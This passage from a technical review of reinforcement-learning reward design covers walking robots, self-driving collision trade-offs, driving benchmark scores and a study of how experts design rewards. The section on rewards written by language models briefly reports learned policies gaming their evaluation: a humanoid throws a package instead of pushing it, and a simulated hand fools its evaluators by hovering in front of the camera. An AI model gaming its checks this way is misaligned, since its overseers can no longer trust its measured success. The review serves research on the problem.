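Since k is below 1, this makes k slightly larger each time. It reaches 0.41 after 100 rounds, 0.76 after 500 and 0.94 after 1,000. So the robot learns to walk while the penalties on movement are small and refines its walk as they grow. A designer can choose the starting value by watching the first hundred rounds and lowering it if the robot tends to stand still. *RMA* also starts with very small penalties and raises them on a fixed schedule.

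With this training, the physical ANYmal followed speed commands more accurately than with the best earlier controller, and used an average torque of 8.23 Nm instead of 11.7. A second policy, trained for speed, reached 1.5 m/s, 25% above the robot's previous record. These results don't measure the effect of the schedule alone, because they also depended on a learned model of the motors, without which the robot could not take a step. The rewards still needed tuning even with the schedule. Designing the reward for walking took about two days, and the reward for getting up after a fall took about a week, largely because it was difficult to express safety concerns such as hard impacts as penalties.

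Freitag, Ceder and colleagues (2025), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions*, tested the idea more directly. At Chalmers University of Technology, they divided the reward into two parts:

r = r_base + w · r_aux

The base part rewards the task, and the auxiliary part covers how the robot should perform it. The method trains on the base part alone until the policy's own estimate of its future reward is high, then switches to the full sum. The system stores both scores for every step, so it can reuse its early experience after the switch.

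They compared this two-stage training with training on the full reward throughout, using 15 simulated control tasks, two training algorithms and four runs of each. The auxiliary part of the reward penalised large actions. Two-stage training did as well or better in almost every case. It helped most in tasks such as making a cheetah run, where agents trained on the full reward throughout sometimes learned nothing of the task and earned most of their reward by keeping their actions small. It made little difference in balancing a pole on a cart, where small actions are useful anyway, and it could not help in tasks too hard to learn even without the penalty.

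Freitag and colleagues then trained a simulated wheeled robot to reach a goal among obstacles. The base reward was 100 for arriving, plus a potential-based bonus for progress along a planned path. The auxiliary reward favored a steady speed, gentle acceleration and staying near the path. As the weight of the auxiliary reward rose, the two-stage method's advantage grew, and one version kept a high success rate at every weight they tried.

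Two of their design choices show how penalties can discourage more than the designer intends. They left out a penalty for collisions because early tests showed that it mainly hindered exploration and did not improve the final policy. They also scaled the auxiliary components from −1 to 1 instead of from −1 to 0. If every step brings a penalty, a robot can reduce its total penalty by crashing immediately.

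Raising the penalties gradually may matter less than delaying them. The wheeled robot's success rate hardly changed when Freitag and colleagues spread the increase over 50,000 or 100,000 steps. All their tests were in simulation, though, and they cite a 2024 study by Pathare and colleagues that found staged rewards largely ineffective for self-driving trucks. Delaying the penalties also cannot fix a reward under which standing still is the best policy, because the full penalties eventually apply.

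### Tracing a behaviour to a component

A designer who sees a robot standing still may not know which penalty is responsible. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, developed a way to find out. Many training algorithms learn an estimate Q of the total future reward that will follow each possible action, and they adjust the policy towards actions with a higher estimate. MacGlashan and colleagues have the algorithm learn a separate estimate for each component. For a reward that is a weighted sum, the overall estimate is then

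Q = w₁Q₁ + w₂Q₂ + … + wₙQₙ

They measure a component's influence by leaving it out of the sum and calculating how much this changes the direction in which training would adjust the action. In a weighted sum, this change is how steeply the component's own term, wᵢQᵢ, rises or falls as the action changes. A large term can therefore have no influence. For example, if a robot can expect 50 points for staying upright whatever it does next, those points don't affect its choice, but a term that ranges from 1 to 3 depending on the action may decide it.

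They applied this to a simulated two-legged walker on an obstacle course. Its reward had components for moving forward, falling, effort and head movement. Early in training the walker often stood still, and the penalty for falling had much more influence than the reward for moving forward. The walker's estimate of the forward-movement reward was close to zero, so it stayed where it was. Random movements are far more likely to cause a fall than forward progress, so the walker had learned about falling first.

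The remedy was to start the weight on falling at about 0.01 and raise it to 1 during training. In ten runs, this clearly increased the distance the walker covered in the first 200,000 updates. The walker eventually learned a good policy with the original weights too, so the benefit was faster learning. Reducing the penalty for effort would not have addressed the cause, because this walker stood still to avoid falling rather than to avoid the penalty for moving, as Hwangbo's robot had.

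The separate estimates also revealed faults unrelated to the weights. In a simulated moon landing, the estimate for the landing reward was wrong after touchdown. The simulator gave this reward many steps after touchdown, and nothing the agent could observe changed in the meantime. Adding a timer to the agent's observations improved the estimate. In the same task, the agent sometimes predicted a positive return from the crash penalty, which can never be positive.

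Learning many estimates is harder than learning one. A simple version of the method performed clearly worse than the standard algorithm, and MacGlashan and colleagues had to make two corrections before the method matched that algorithm across eight tasks. The estimates also describe only the current policy, so they can show that the penalty for falling is keeping a walker still, but not what the walker will do after training with a different weight.

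### Automatic weights and rewards written by language models

Xie and colleagues use a method called MORSE to try to avoid tuning the weights by hand. The designer supplies the components and a test of success, and the program searches for the weights, which can vary with the robot's situation. An inner loop trains a policy on the current weights. An outer loop estimates how a small change in the weights would affect the success rate and adjusts them accordingly.

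Small adjustments to the weights often stop at a local peak in performance. Xie and colleagues found many such peaks when they trained separate policies on about 100 sets of weights for a simulated two-legged walker with three reward components. MORSE therefore sometimes jumps to new weights when progress stalls. The chance of a jump equals the current failure rate, so a policy that succeeds in 30% of its attempts triggers a jump with probability 0.7. MORSE favors weights unlike those it has already tried, and it restarts the policy after each jump.

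In the first test, on 30 artificial functions with a best possible score of 1, MORSE averaged 0.87, compared with 0.66 for small adjustments alone. Jumping to random weights averaged 0.84, so most of the gain came from the jumps themselves and little from MORSE's preference for unfamiliar weights.

The robot tests covered eight simulated tasks with eight runs each. One was the nine-component A1 reward from Isaac Lab, which resembles the ANYmal reward but penalises a tilted body instead of contacts. Another had a robot arm lift a cube to a target, with five components:

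| Component | Hand-tuned weight |
|---|---|
| Gripper close to the cube | 1 |
| Cube more than 4 cm up | 15 |
| Cube near the target | 16 |
| Cube very near the target | 5 |
| Squared change in action | −0.0001 |

The two components for nearness to the target count only while the cube is in the air, so the arm cannot earn them by pushing the cube along the table. Across the eight tasks, MORSE consistently beat small adjustments alone and did about as well as the hand-tuned weights.

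This saves work on the weights but moves some of the designer's judgement into the test of success. The A1 passes if it stays up for the whole run and keeps its speed error below 0.22 and its squared change in action below 40. The test ignores torque and the other penalties except where they affect these results. Xie and colleagues set the action limits by training a policy on the hand-tuned weights and measuring its behaviour. The search's target therefore came from an existing solution, which a designer with a new robot would not have.

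Language models can write both the components of a reward and their weights. Eureka (Ma and colleagues, 2023) has a language model write several reward functions as code, trains a policy on each and keeps the best. The model then revises the code using the policy's success rate and the average value of each component. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) reports that such rewards matched or beat those written by human experts on standard walking and manipulation tasks.

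However, success rates can miss bad behaviour. Lee and colleagues asked for a reward that would make a simulated humanoid walk to a package, stand behind it and push it to a target while staying in contact with it. With Eureka's reward, the humanoid threw the package. The success rate didn't reveal this fault because the package still reached the target.

In the Reward Design Agent, a model trained on images and text divides the instruction into subtasks, such as standing behind the package and pushing it, and writes several candidate rewards. After training, the model uses videos of each policy to score every subtask from 0 to 1 and explains the scores. The program keeps the candidate with the highest average score and returns the explanations to the model, which rewrites both the subtasks and the reward. For example, a comment that the humanoid keeps throwing the package can lead to a specific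 correction.

Lee and colleagues tested the agent on 12 tabletop tasks and 4 humanoid tasks. Its policies followed the instructions much more closely than Eureka's, and it was the only method to solve the hardest tabletop task, plugging in a charger. On some tasks, though, its success rate was lower than Eureka's. A model of the same general kind also judged how well the final policies followed instructions, so some of the measured improvement could come from behaviour that only looks right on video, as when the simulated hand fooled its human evaluators by hovering in front of the camera.

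### Limits in place of penalties

Many penalties in a walking reward stand in for limits. A joint can turn only so far and a motor can produce only so much torque, and designers rarely want to risk breaking a motor for a little more speed. Kim and colleagues therefore kept three reward components, for following commands, using little torque and moving smoothly, and turned the rest into 11 constraints. Their algorithm maximises the reward while applying a penalty that grows steeply as the policy approaches a limit and is almost zero far from it.

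Six of the constraints limit how often something undesirable happens. They cover joint angle, joint speed, torque, contact by parts other than the feet, the height and tilt of the body, and deviation from the chosen gait. The other five limit averages, such as how fast a foot slides on the ground or how high it lifts. An engineer who wants the feet to rise 7 cm can enter that height directly, and the program can read the limits on torque and joint speed from the robot's technical description.

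Kim and colleagues trained policies for six four-legged robots and one two-legged robot, with masses from 11 to 135 kg. They used three reward weights and changed only the torque weight from robot to robot. They also adjusted some limits to fit each robot, since lifting the feet by 7 cm is too much for a small one. They set the hip range of the two-legged robot by watching videos of it walking. Two of the policies also ran on physical robots, over stairs, slippery hills and loose planks.

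To see what constraints save compared with penalties, researchers started with a robot that had learned to run from a simple reward for speed and low torque. Its body touched the ground, its feet slipped and it did not trot. They corrected these faults once with penalties and once with constraints, changing one setting per training run.

| | Training runs | Speed reward | Body contact | Foot slip (m/s) | Gait error |
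|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | – | 0.94 | 0.32 | 1.10 | 0.50 |
| With penalties | 9 | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| With constraints | 3 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.024 |

The developers had to raise the weight of the penalty on body contact from 1 to 100 and then to 10,000 before it worked. At a weight of 10,000, the penalty on slipping cut the speed reward from 0.96 to 0.78, so they reduced that weight to 1,000. The penalty that finally produced a trot increased foot slipping again. In contrast, each constraint worked at the first value they tried. This was a single demonstration by the method's own developers, who knew suitable limits in advance, so the ratio of nine to three is only a rough guide. The interactions between the penalties explain the difference better than that ratio does.

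A second comparison tested whether the settings would also work on another robot. Kim and colleagues tuned a reward with twelve components for Raibo, a four-legged robot, and applied it to ANYmal C, which is about twice as heavy. They changed only the torque weight, reducing it in inverse proportion to the robot's mass. ANYmal followed commands poorly and bent its joints far from their normal positions, because the penalty that had prevented this on Raibo was too small on the heavier robot. With the constraints, the settings for Raibo also worked on ANYmal.

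Raibo itself followed commands less accurately with the constraints, with an error of 0.50 compared with 0.36 for the twelve-component reward. Kim and colleagues traced the gap to the formula for the speed reward. When they used the same bell-shaped formula in both setups, the errors were 0.37 and 0.36 at similar torque.

The limits also allow some violations. Kim and colleagues found a limit of zero too hard to meet when the policy and the terrain vary at random, so they allowed unwanted body contact in 2.5% of time steps. The policy acts 100 times a second, so this permits an average of 2.5 such steps per second. In simulation, the trained Raibo made unwanted contact in only 0.2% of steps. During about 25 minutes of outdoor walking, the physical robot exceeded its limits at rates of 0.7% for joint angle, 0.1% for joint speed and 0.2% for torque.

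## How many collisions published self-driving rewards accept

A self-driving car's reward usually adds points for progress and subtracts points for a collision. These two amounts determine how often the car can crash and still score higher than if it stayed parked. If a car earns 1 point per kilometre and loses 95 points per collision, it scores higher than a parked car only if it averages more than 95 km per collision. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) calculated this break-even distance for published rewards. None of the rewards they could test had a break-even distance longer than their estimate of how far a drunk 16- or 17-year-old drives per collision.

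Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten in detail. Only one of the ten fully stated its reward, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending a run, so they asked the researchers for the missing details. They then applied eight checks. A reward has a fault if it contains unsafe shaping rewards, ranks two drives differently from the way people would, implies an unacceptable tolerance for risk, or has a loophole that trained policies exploit. The other four problems are only warning signs: a component is missing, two components count the same outcome, the designers tuned the reward by trial and error, or the published description is incomplete.

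### Crashing halfway or staying parked

Thirteen of the 19 papers used shaping rewards, such as points for overtaking or penalties for changing lanes or leaving the lane centre. The behaviour these rewards encourage often goes with good driving, but not always. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving over to give an erratic pedestrian more room. Eight of the thirteen were among the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely, and none of those eight separated its shaping rewards from the true reward or discussed a guarantee like the one for potential-based bonuses.

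For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. They presumed that anyone with a stake would prefer the parked car. They could make the comparison for nine of the ten rewards, and seven of those gave the crashing car a higher return. One of the seven came from a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. The table gives the estimated returns for five of the nine.

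| Task | Year | Crash halfway | Parked | Completed drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City driving in the CARLA simulator | 2017 | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Roundabout | 2019 | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Motorway | 2019 | 673.9 | 0 | 1,357.9 |
| Intersection | 2018 | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Crowd of pedestrians | 2019 | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |

The paper's appendix lists −515.71 for the crash in the crowd, but the paper's formula gives about −2,342, which matches its later results.

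In the first three tasks, a car that crashes halfway earns about half as much as one that completes the drive, so the penalty for the collision itself is very small. The CARLA reward gives 1 point per metre. It deducts 0.00002 points for wrecking the car completely and 2 for swerving fully into the other lane. Because a collision ends the run, the car mainly loses the points it would have earned on the rest of the route. Training therefore favours a completed drive over a crash, but a car that crashed halfway through every trip would earn more than one that stayed parked.

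### From a reward to a crash rate

The rewards for the intersection and the crowd were the two that passed this check. For the third check, Knox and colleagues calculated how risky driving could become before parking scored higher. They used the break-even gamble from the continuity axiom. A drive succeeds with probability p and otherwise ends in a crash halfway, and they solved for the p that makes this gamble worth exactly as much as staying parked:

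G(idle) = p G(success) + (1 − p) G(crash)

Here G is the return of each kind of drive. Rearranging gives

p = [G(idle) − G(crash)] / [G(success) − G(crash)]

At the break-even point, the car completes p/(1 − p) drives for every crash. Each completed drive covers the whole route and each crash covers half of it, so the distance per collision is

(p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × route length

Suppose a route is 10 km long, and the reward is 10 for completing it, 0 for staying parked and −90 for crashing. If p is the probability of completing the route, driving and staying parked score the same on average when 10p − 90(1 − p) = 0, which gives p = 0.9. At that rate, the car completes nine drives for each crash. If crashes happen halfway along the route on average, it covers (9 + 0.5) × 10 = 95 km per collision. A car that crashes less often than this scores higher by driving than by staying parked.

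Comparing the collision penalty with the reward for progress gives the same figure. If the car earns its 10 points evenly, at 1 per kilometre, it has 5 points at the halfway mark. A return of −90 then means that the collision took away 95 points, which the car needs 95 km to earn back.

A designer who wanted to accept at most one collision per million kilometres would need a far larger penalty. A million kilometres is 100,000 routes, so p/(1 − p) must be 99,999.5 and the return for a crash must be −10 × 99,999.5 = −999,995. That is about 11,000 times the loss in the first example.

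The intersection reward, which Isele and colleagues published in 2018, shows how the calculation works on a real case. The car loses 0.01 points for every step of 0.2 seconds, loses 10 for a collision and gains 1 for reaching the other side. Knox and colleagues assumed a path of about 20 metres and a crossing time of 4 seconds, or 20 steps. The three returns are:

- *Success*: 1 − (20 × 0.01) = 0.8
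- *Crash halfway*: −10 − (10 × 0.01) = −10.1
- *Waiting until the 20-second time limit*: −(100 × 0.01) = −1

So p = (−1 + 10.1) / (0.8 + 10.1) = 0.835, and the break-even distance per collision is (0.835/0.165 + 0.5) × 0.02 km, or about 0.11 km. A car that crashed on one crossing in seven would score higher than a car that never set off. This is partly due to the time penalty, without which the break-even distance would be about 0.26 km.

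The crowd reward was the strictest of the nine, but it still scored driving above staying parked as long as the car averaged more than 1.02 km per collision. For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated the crash rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 by multiplying that age group's rate of police-reported crashes by 37. Under the crowd reward, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as those drivers and still score higher by driving than by staying parked.

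This comparison is rough. Police reports miss many minor collisions, and a kilometre through a crowd is riskier than an average kilometre on the road. Knox and colleagues also had to assume many of the speeds and route lengths. These problems probably don't explain a 2,000-fold difference, though.

### The worry that the car would never move

One reason to keep collision penalties low is that an untrained car crashes often. With a realistic penalty, it may correctly learn that it is not safe enough to drive, then stay still and never improve. Hwangbo and colleagues' walking robot got stuck in the same kind of local optimum.

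Some cars have learned not to move, but under a reward that gave nothing for progress. *DriveMind* (2025) describes an earlier reward that gave −1 for a collision and 0 for everything else, and reports that one algorithm trained on it settled on speeds near zero. Standing still is the best policy under that reward because driving can only lose points. The result shows that a car needs a reward for progress, but it doesn't show that a large collision penalty does harm when progress is also rewarded.

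Knox and colleagues reply that a designer can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or begin with a small collision penalty and raise it to its true value during training. They add that no single low penalty would work, because how large a penalty a car can face without learning not to drive depends on how well it currently drives. The penalty would have to grow as the car improved. They argue that the true reward should stay fixed and reflect the risk people will accept, and that any temporary reduction in the collision penalty should count as shaping. They did not test this on a car. The staged penalties that helped walking robots offer some support, but the trial with self-driving trucks found little benefit from staged rewards.

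*CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a low collision penalty, so that an untrained car would not lose points overall by starting to drive. The car earns up to 100 points for completing a route. At each step, its reward is the percentage of the route just covered, multiplied by factors between 0 and 1 for faults such as speeding. A collision ends the run and subtracts only 1 point.

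This reward fails Knox and colleagues' parked-car test, since a crash halfway returns 49 and staying parked returns 0. Yet the trained car hit other vehicles about a seventh as often as one trained on Roach, the most popular earlier method for the same simulator. The car has a strong incentive not to crash halfway, because it would lose the other 50 points, but the incentive weakens towards the end of the route, where a crash loses little more than the 1-point penalty. A reward can therefore fail the test and still produce a comparatively careful driver, but its return can't be used to judge whether the car is safe enough to put on a road.

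Roach's reward could also teach the car to stay still. It gave points for matching a target speed, position and direction, and at a red light the target speed was zero. Lights in the simulator stay red for a long time and green only briefly, so the car sometimes learned to sit through the green light and collect points when it turned red again. Many cars eventually stopped doing this, but they still slowed down as they approached a green light.

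Jaeger and colleagues measured performance with a driving score out of 100, which multiplies the share of the route completed by penalties for violations. When each training update used 1,024 steps of experience, the car trained with Roach's reward stayed still on many routes and scored 2, while the car trained with the new, simpler reward scored 38. With 256 steps per update, the car trained with Roach's reward did better, scoring 34 against 21. The new reward gives the car less guidance and seems to need more experience per update.

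### Missing components, double counting and money

Training takes no account of anything the reward leaves out. A car rewarded for progress but not for its passengers' experience, for example, may accelerate and brake hard. Knox and colleagues list eight kinds of outcome that a driving reward might need to cover: progress, travel time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and effects on the world outside. Official measures cover far fewer. The miles per disengagement that California requires companies to report cover only distance and one kind of failure, in which the automated mode switches off or a safety driver takes over.

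The opposite fault is to count an outcome twice. A reward might have one penalty for collisions and another for repair costs. Both penalise crash damage to the car, so that damage gets more weight than the designer intended. The designer can't just remove either penalty, because the collision penalty also covers injured people and the repair penalty also covers ordinary wear. Knox and colleagues suggest splitting the collision penalty into harm to people and animals, harm to other objects, and repairs to the car, then removing the repairs part.

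Even one component can be difficult to measure. If progress is measured as the share of the route completed, a taxi that always drops its passengers halfway scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Knox and colleagues would prefer the taxi that cancels. How much a failed trip matters also depends on why the passenger is travelling, since someone collecting urgent medicine loses more than someone buying a snack.

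Knox and colleagues propose combining the components by expressing each one in money and adding the amounts without weights. The reward would be the expected change in net profit across everyone the drive affects. Some prices already exist. The US Department of Transportation put the value of a statistical life, which it uses to judge spending on small reductions in the risk of death, at $11.6 million in 2020. Other outcomes are harder to price. Breaking a traffic law, for example, can lead to a fine or time in court or prison, and can also take up police time.

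Expressing the reward in money makes the exchange rate between driving and deaths visible. Suppose driving is worth $1 per kilometre to everyone involved, and deaths are the only harm. At $11.6 million per life, driving would break even with staying parked at one death per 11.6 million km. Someone still has to decide whether that rate is acceptable, but people can debate it in a way they cannot debate a penalty of 10 points.

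### Driving scores that multiply safety checks

Many researchers now measure driving policies with composite scores that treat some safety violations as failures rather than as costs to add up. *NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a benchmark of short, difficult scenes from recorded traffic. The policy plans a path for the next four seconds, and a simulator moves the car along it while the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements. The score for each scene is

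collision check × road check × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) / 12

Each part lies between 0 and 1. The collision check is 0 if the car is at fault for hitting a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist, and 0.5 if it hits a static object. The road check is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area. Progress is the distance the car covers divided by the distance a rule-based planner could safely cover. The time-to-collision part is 0 if the car ever comes too close to hitting another vehicle at its current speed and direction. Comfort depends on limits for acceleration and jerk (how quickly the acceleration changes).

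The formula comes from nuPlan, an older simulator in which the car keeps responding to traffic for 15 seconds. Jaeger and colleagues describe nuPlan's score as a weighted average of progress, time to collision, speed-limit compliance and comfort that drops to zero after a collision or another serious violation.

Within a scene, no amount of progress makes up for hitting a pedestrian. But the benchmark averages scores over thousands of scenes, so progress in some can make up for collisions in others. A stationary car with no progress and full marks for time to collision and comfort scores 7/12, or 0.58. A crash correctly scores lower, at 0. However, a car that drove perfectly in 60% of the scenes and hit someone in the other 40% would average 0.60, more than the car that never moved.

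The same trade-off applies to more realistic policies. A car that never crashes, with a progress of 0.8 and full marks for everything else, averages 0.917. A bolder car with a progress of 0.9 scores 0.958 whenever it doesn't crash, so it can crash in one scene in 24 and still average slightly more. At four seconds per scene, that is one crash for every 96 seconds of difficult driving. The published averages for each component don't fully show this trade-off because, as *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) notes, multiplying them does not give the overall score.

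The second version of NAVSIM adds checks for driving in the right direction and obeying traffic lights. *Vault* (2026) gives the scoring formula, which multiplies four checks by a weighted average of progress, time to collision, lane keeping and two measures of comfort. The second version also waives many penalties when the human driver in the recording committed the same violation.

NAVSIM scores a four-second plan, which is only a proxy for a whole drive. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared the published NAVSIM scores of eight driving systems with their scores on Bench2Drive, where the car drives whole routes among traffic that reacts to it. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.90. Progress alone had a correlation of 0.83 with the Bench2Drive score, and the collision check only 0.45, partly because all eight systems already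 scored near the maximum on that check.

SafeDrive, a cautious system, ranked third of the eight on NAVSIM but fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute this to Bench2Drive's penalties for driving too slowly. That explanation is doubtful, because most of the scores they compare come from a version of the test that, they say, reports slow driving separately. In the version that includes it in the score, each instance of driving too slowly multiplies the score by 0.7 and hitting a pedestrian multiplies it by 0.5, so driving too slowly twice lowers the score slightly more than hitting a pedestrian.

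### Policies trained on the scores

Researchers now also use these scores as rewards, which can improve driving beyond the four-second test. *DriveReward* (2026) started with a policy that had learned from examples and trained it further on the NAVSIM score. The policy's score for driving whole routes rose from 40.2 to 55.0. Changing the formula may add little once a policy has trained on the original. *CARE-Drive* (2026) added a bonus for progress that counted only when the car was safe, and the NAVSIM score rose by 0.1 points out of 100.

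In *When the Score Becomes the Target*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) examined what else changes when policies train on such scores. They first looked for a missing component. The original NAVSIM score gives no weight to driving in the right direction, so they took planned paths in the correct lane and shifted them sideways into oncoming lanes. They kept 42 pairs that matched on everything the score measures. The wrong-way paths went an average of 8.8 metres against the traffic, but their scores differed from those of the correct paths by only 0.00002.

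They then compared published policies before and after reinforcement learning. The smaller version of ReCogDrive, which trained on the NAVSIM score, improved from 0.863 to 0.905, but its compliance with driving direction fell from 0.980 to 0.967 and the jitter in its planned heading more than tripled. The score includes comfort only as a limit, which plans failed 0.14% of the time across the NAVSIM tests. The simulator's controller also smooths out much of the jitter before the score measures the car's motion.

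NoRD, another policy trained on the score, improved in almost every respect, including direction and jitter. It started from a much lower score, so it had more room to improve. It also chooses from a fixed set of paths taken from human driving, which may have kept it from planning erratic ones, although Zhu and colleagues did not test this.

Another experiment tested whether the gains depended on the simulator's controller. In 288 difficult scenes, the policies made a new plan every half second for four seconds. In one setting the usual controller steered the car along each plan, and in the other the simulator moved the car exactly as planned. The table gives the average NAVSIM scores before and after reinforcement learning.

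| Policy | With controller, before | With controller, after | Exactly as planned, before | Exactly as planned, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive (smaller version) | 0.580 | 0.798 | 0.688 | 0.452 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.697 | 0.834 | 0.787 | 0.398 |
| NoRD | 0.462 | 0.648 | 0.516 | 0.672 |

Training improved ReCogDrive and Qwen-Drive when the controller steered, but made them worse when the car followed their plans exactly. After training on a modified version of the score, Qwen-Drive left the road 27 times with the controller, down from 66, but 111 times when it followed its plans exactly, up from 26. The controller may have been filtering out erratic plans, so that training never had to correct them, but Zhu and colleagues have not isolated the cause. Following plans exactly is not necessarily more realistic, since real cars also have controllers, but the results show that the higher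 scores partly reflected how the simulator carried out plans.

They found a milder problem on nuPlan. Plan-R1, a policy trained on a variant of nuPlan's score, scored higher, left the road less often and planned steadier paths. But its most abrupt changes in acceleration became slightly worse, and the pass-or-fail comfort component reflected little of this.

Adding the missing components to the score helps reveal such faults. In the official two-stage test of NAVSIM's second version, the smaller ReCogDrive's overall score did not clearly change after reinforcement learning (0.278 before and 0.270 after), while NoRD's rose from 0.178 to 0.257. One of ReCogDrive's comfort measures fell from 0.764 to 0.329 in the original scenes.

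Some designers look for loopholes before they train. *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a different score, which compares a planned path with up to three paths that human raters have graded. The score checks the car's position only at three and five seconds, so a policy could stray from the rated path in between. It also counts only the best match, so a policy could learn to copy whichever highly rated path was easiest. For training, the researchers checked the position every second from one to five seconds and averaged over the rated paths, giving more weight to those with higher ratings. They kept the original score for the final test.

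## What thirty experts did when asked to design a reward

Trial and error is the usual way to design a reward. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 people who work with reinforcement learning, and 22 of them (92%) had refined their latest reward that way. Thirteen had changed it because learning stalled, and seven because the agent had found a loophole. Booth and colleagues then gave 30 experts a small task with a known measure of success and watched them design a reward for it.

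### The Hungry Thirsty task

The task, called Hungry Thirsty, takes place on a four-by-four grid with some walls. Food lies in one random corner and water in another. On each of 200 steps, the agent moves one square, eats, or drinks. It is hungry unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only when it is at the food and isn't thirsty. After a drink, it has a 10% chance per step of becoming thirsty again. The true measure of success is the number of steps on which the agent isn't hungry.

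The reward combines hunger and thirst through four numbers, one for each state:

[hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, neither]

The true measure can serve as the reward, written [0, 0, 1, 1]. With this reward, the agent's best policy is to go to the water when it is thirsty and to the food when it isn't. Thirst matters only because it prevents eating, but designers can add a reward for not being thirsty to help the agent learn to drink.

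### One reward under different training settings

Booth and colleagues first tested whether a good reward stays good when the training settings change. They tried 5,196 sets of four numbers between −1 and 1, after leaving out some that obviously favoured staying at the water. For each set, they trained agents with Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the value of every action in every state. They varied the discount factor and the learning rate (how far each new experience shifts the estimates). In a smaller test, they compared Q-learning with three algorithms that use neural networks: A2C, DDQN and PPO.

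They ranked the rewards by the total number of steps the agents spent without hunger during training. The table compares the rankings from different settings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated and −1 means they are opposite.

| Settings compared | Number of rewards | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factors 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factors 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
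| Discount factors 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rates 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| The other five pairs of algorithms | 107 | −0.08 to 0.13 |

A reward's performance in one setting therefore barely predicted its performance in another. With the reward [−1, −1, −1, 0.1], for example, agents avoided hunger on about 3% of training steps at a discount factor of 0.99 and on about 24% at 0.8. That difference persisted over 1,000 further training runs.

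Some of the low correlation between discount factors is expected, because the discount factor helps determine which policy is best. At a discount factor of 0.5, food nine steps away counts about 1/500 as much as food within reach. But the learning rate doesn't change the best policy, and the correlation between learning rates was just as low. Each score was an average of only ten training runs, so chance probably also lowered the correlations.

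One reward, [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5], did well in several settings. It rescales the true measure and adds a small fixed penalty for every step. It came first at a discount factor of 0.99, and in later runs it did at least as well as the winners for discount factors of 0.8 and 0.5. It fell behind when the learning rate was high.

Booth and colleagues call a reward overfitted if it performs better than another reward in the settings its designer tried but worse across a wider range of settings. Overfitting can make comparisons between algorithms unfair. If a team tunes its reward while using one algorithm, a second algorithm tested on the same reward may look worse than it is.

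### What the experts submitted

The 30 experts came from four American universities. Most were doctoral students, and all had done research on reinforcement learning, used it in research or passed a course that covered it in depth. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, with a $10 bonus for the ten best agents. The first 12 worked on a six-by-six grid, but Booth and colleagues saw them struggle and made the grid smaller for the rest.

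All the available algorithms could learn from the true measure alone, so nobody needed a shaping reward, but 97% of the experts added one. On average, each expert tried about four different rewards.

Booth and colleagues calculated the best policy for each submitted reward and checked whether it performed as well as the best policy for the true measure. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 25 of the 30 rewards passed. When they were in opposite corners, only 14 passed, so 53% of the experts had submitted a reward whose best policy was not the intended one. Bad luck in training can't explain these failures, because the calculation found the best policy directly. However, the calculation used each expert's own discount factor, and that choice may have caused some of the failures.

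The study measured overfitting among the 22 experts who had tried several rewards and whose final one passed in the easier layout. Fifteen of them (68%) had earlier tried a reward that produced at least four more steps without hunger per 200-step run than their final choice, with at least one of three standard algorithms. One expert tried [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which gave DDQN agents 138,092 steps without hunger over 5,000 runs, but submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which gave them 1,031.

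The 68% figure is rough because each discarded reward had three chances to beat the final one, and the test did not account for the algorithm the expert had chosen. The final reward may have been the best for that algorithm.

### Rating states instead of adding up rewards

Most experts (83%) chose their numbers by asking how good it was to be in each state. One reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, that being both was worst, and that avoiding thirst was better than avoiding hunger. That expert chose the reward [−1, 0.3, −0.35, 1], under which the best policy is to stay at the water and drink forever. Training maximises the sum of rewards over time, so a modest reward collected on every step may be worth more than a large one collected only occasionally. Only 30% of the experts mentioned how rewards add up over time, and Booth and colleagues consider overlooking this the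 main cause of the wrong rewards.

Another expert's reward, [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1], shows how the error depends on distance. To simplify the calculation, suppose that the agent always becomes thirsty ten steps after a drink, and ignore discounting. If the food is three steps from the water, a round trip takes 14 steps:

- *Walking to the food (3 steps) and drinking on return (1 step)*: only hungry, 4 × 0.5 = 2
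- *Eating (7 steps)*: neither hungry nor thirsty, 7 × 1 = 7
- *Walking back (3 steps)*: hungry and thirsty, 3 × −0.05 = −0.15

The trip earns 8.85, while 14 steps of drinking at the water earn 14 × 0.5 = 7. If the food is nine steps away, the agent can eat only once before it becomes thirsty, and the round trip takes 20 steps.

| Distance to food | Round trip, expert's reward | Staying at the water, expert's reward | Round trip, true measure | Staying at the water, true measure |
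|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 8.85 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| 9 steps | 5.55 | 10 | 1 | 0 |

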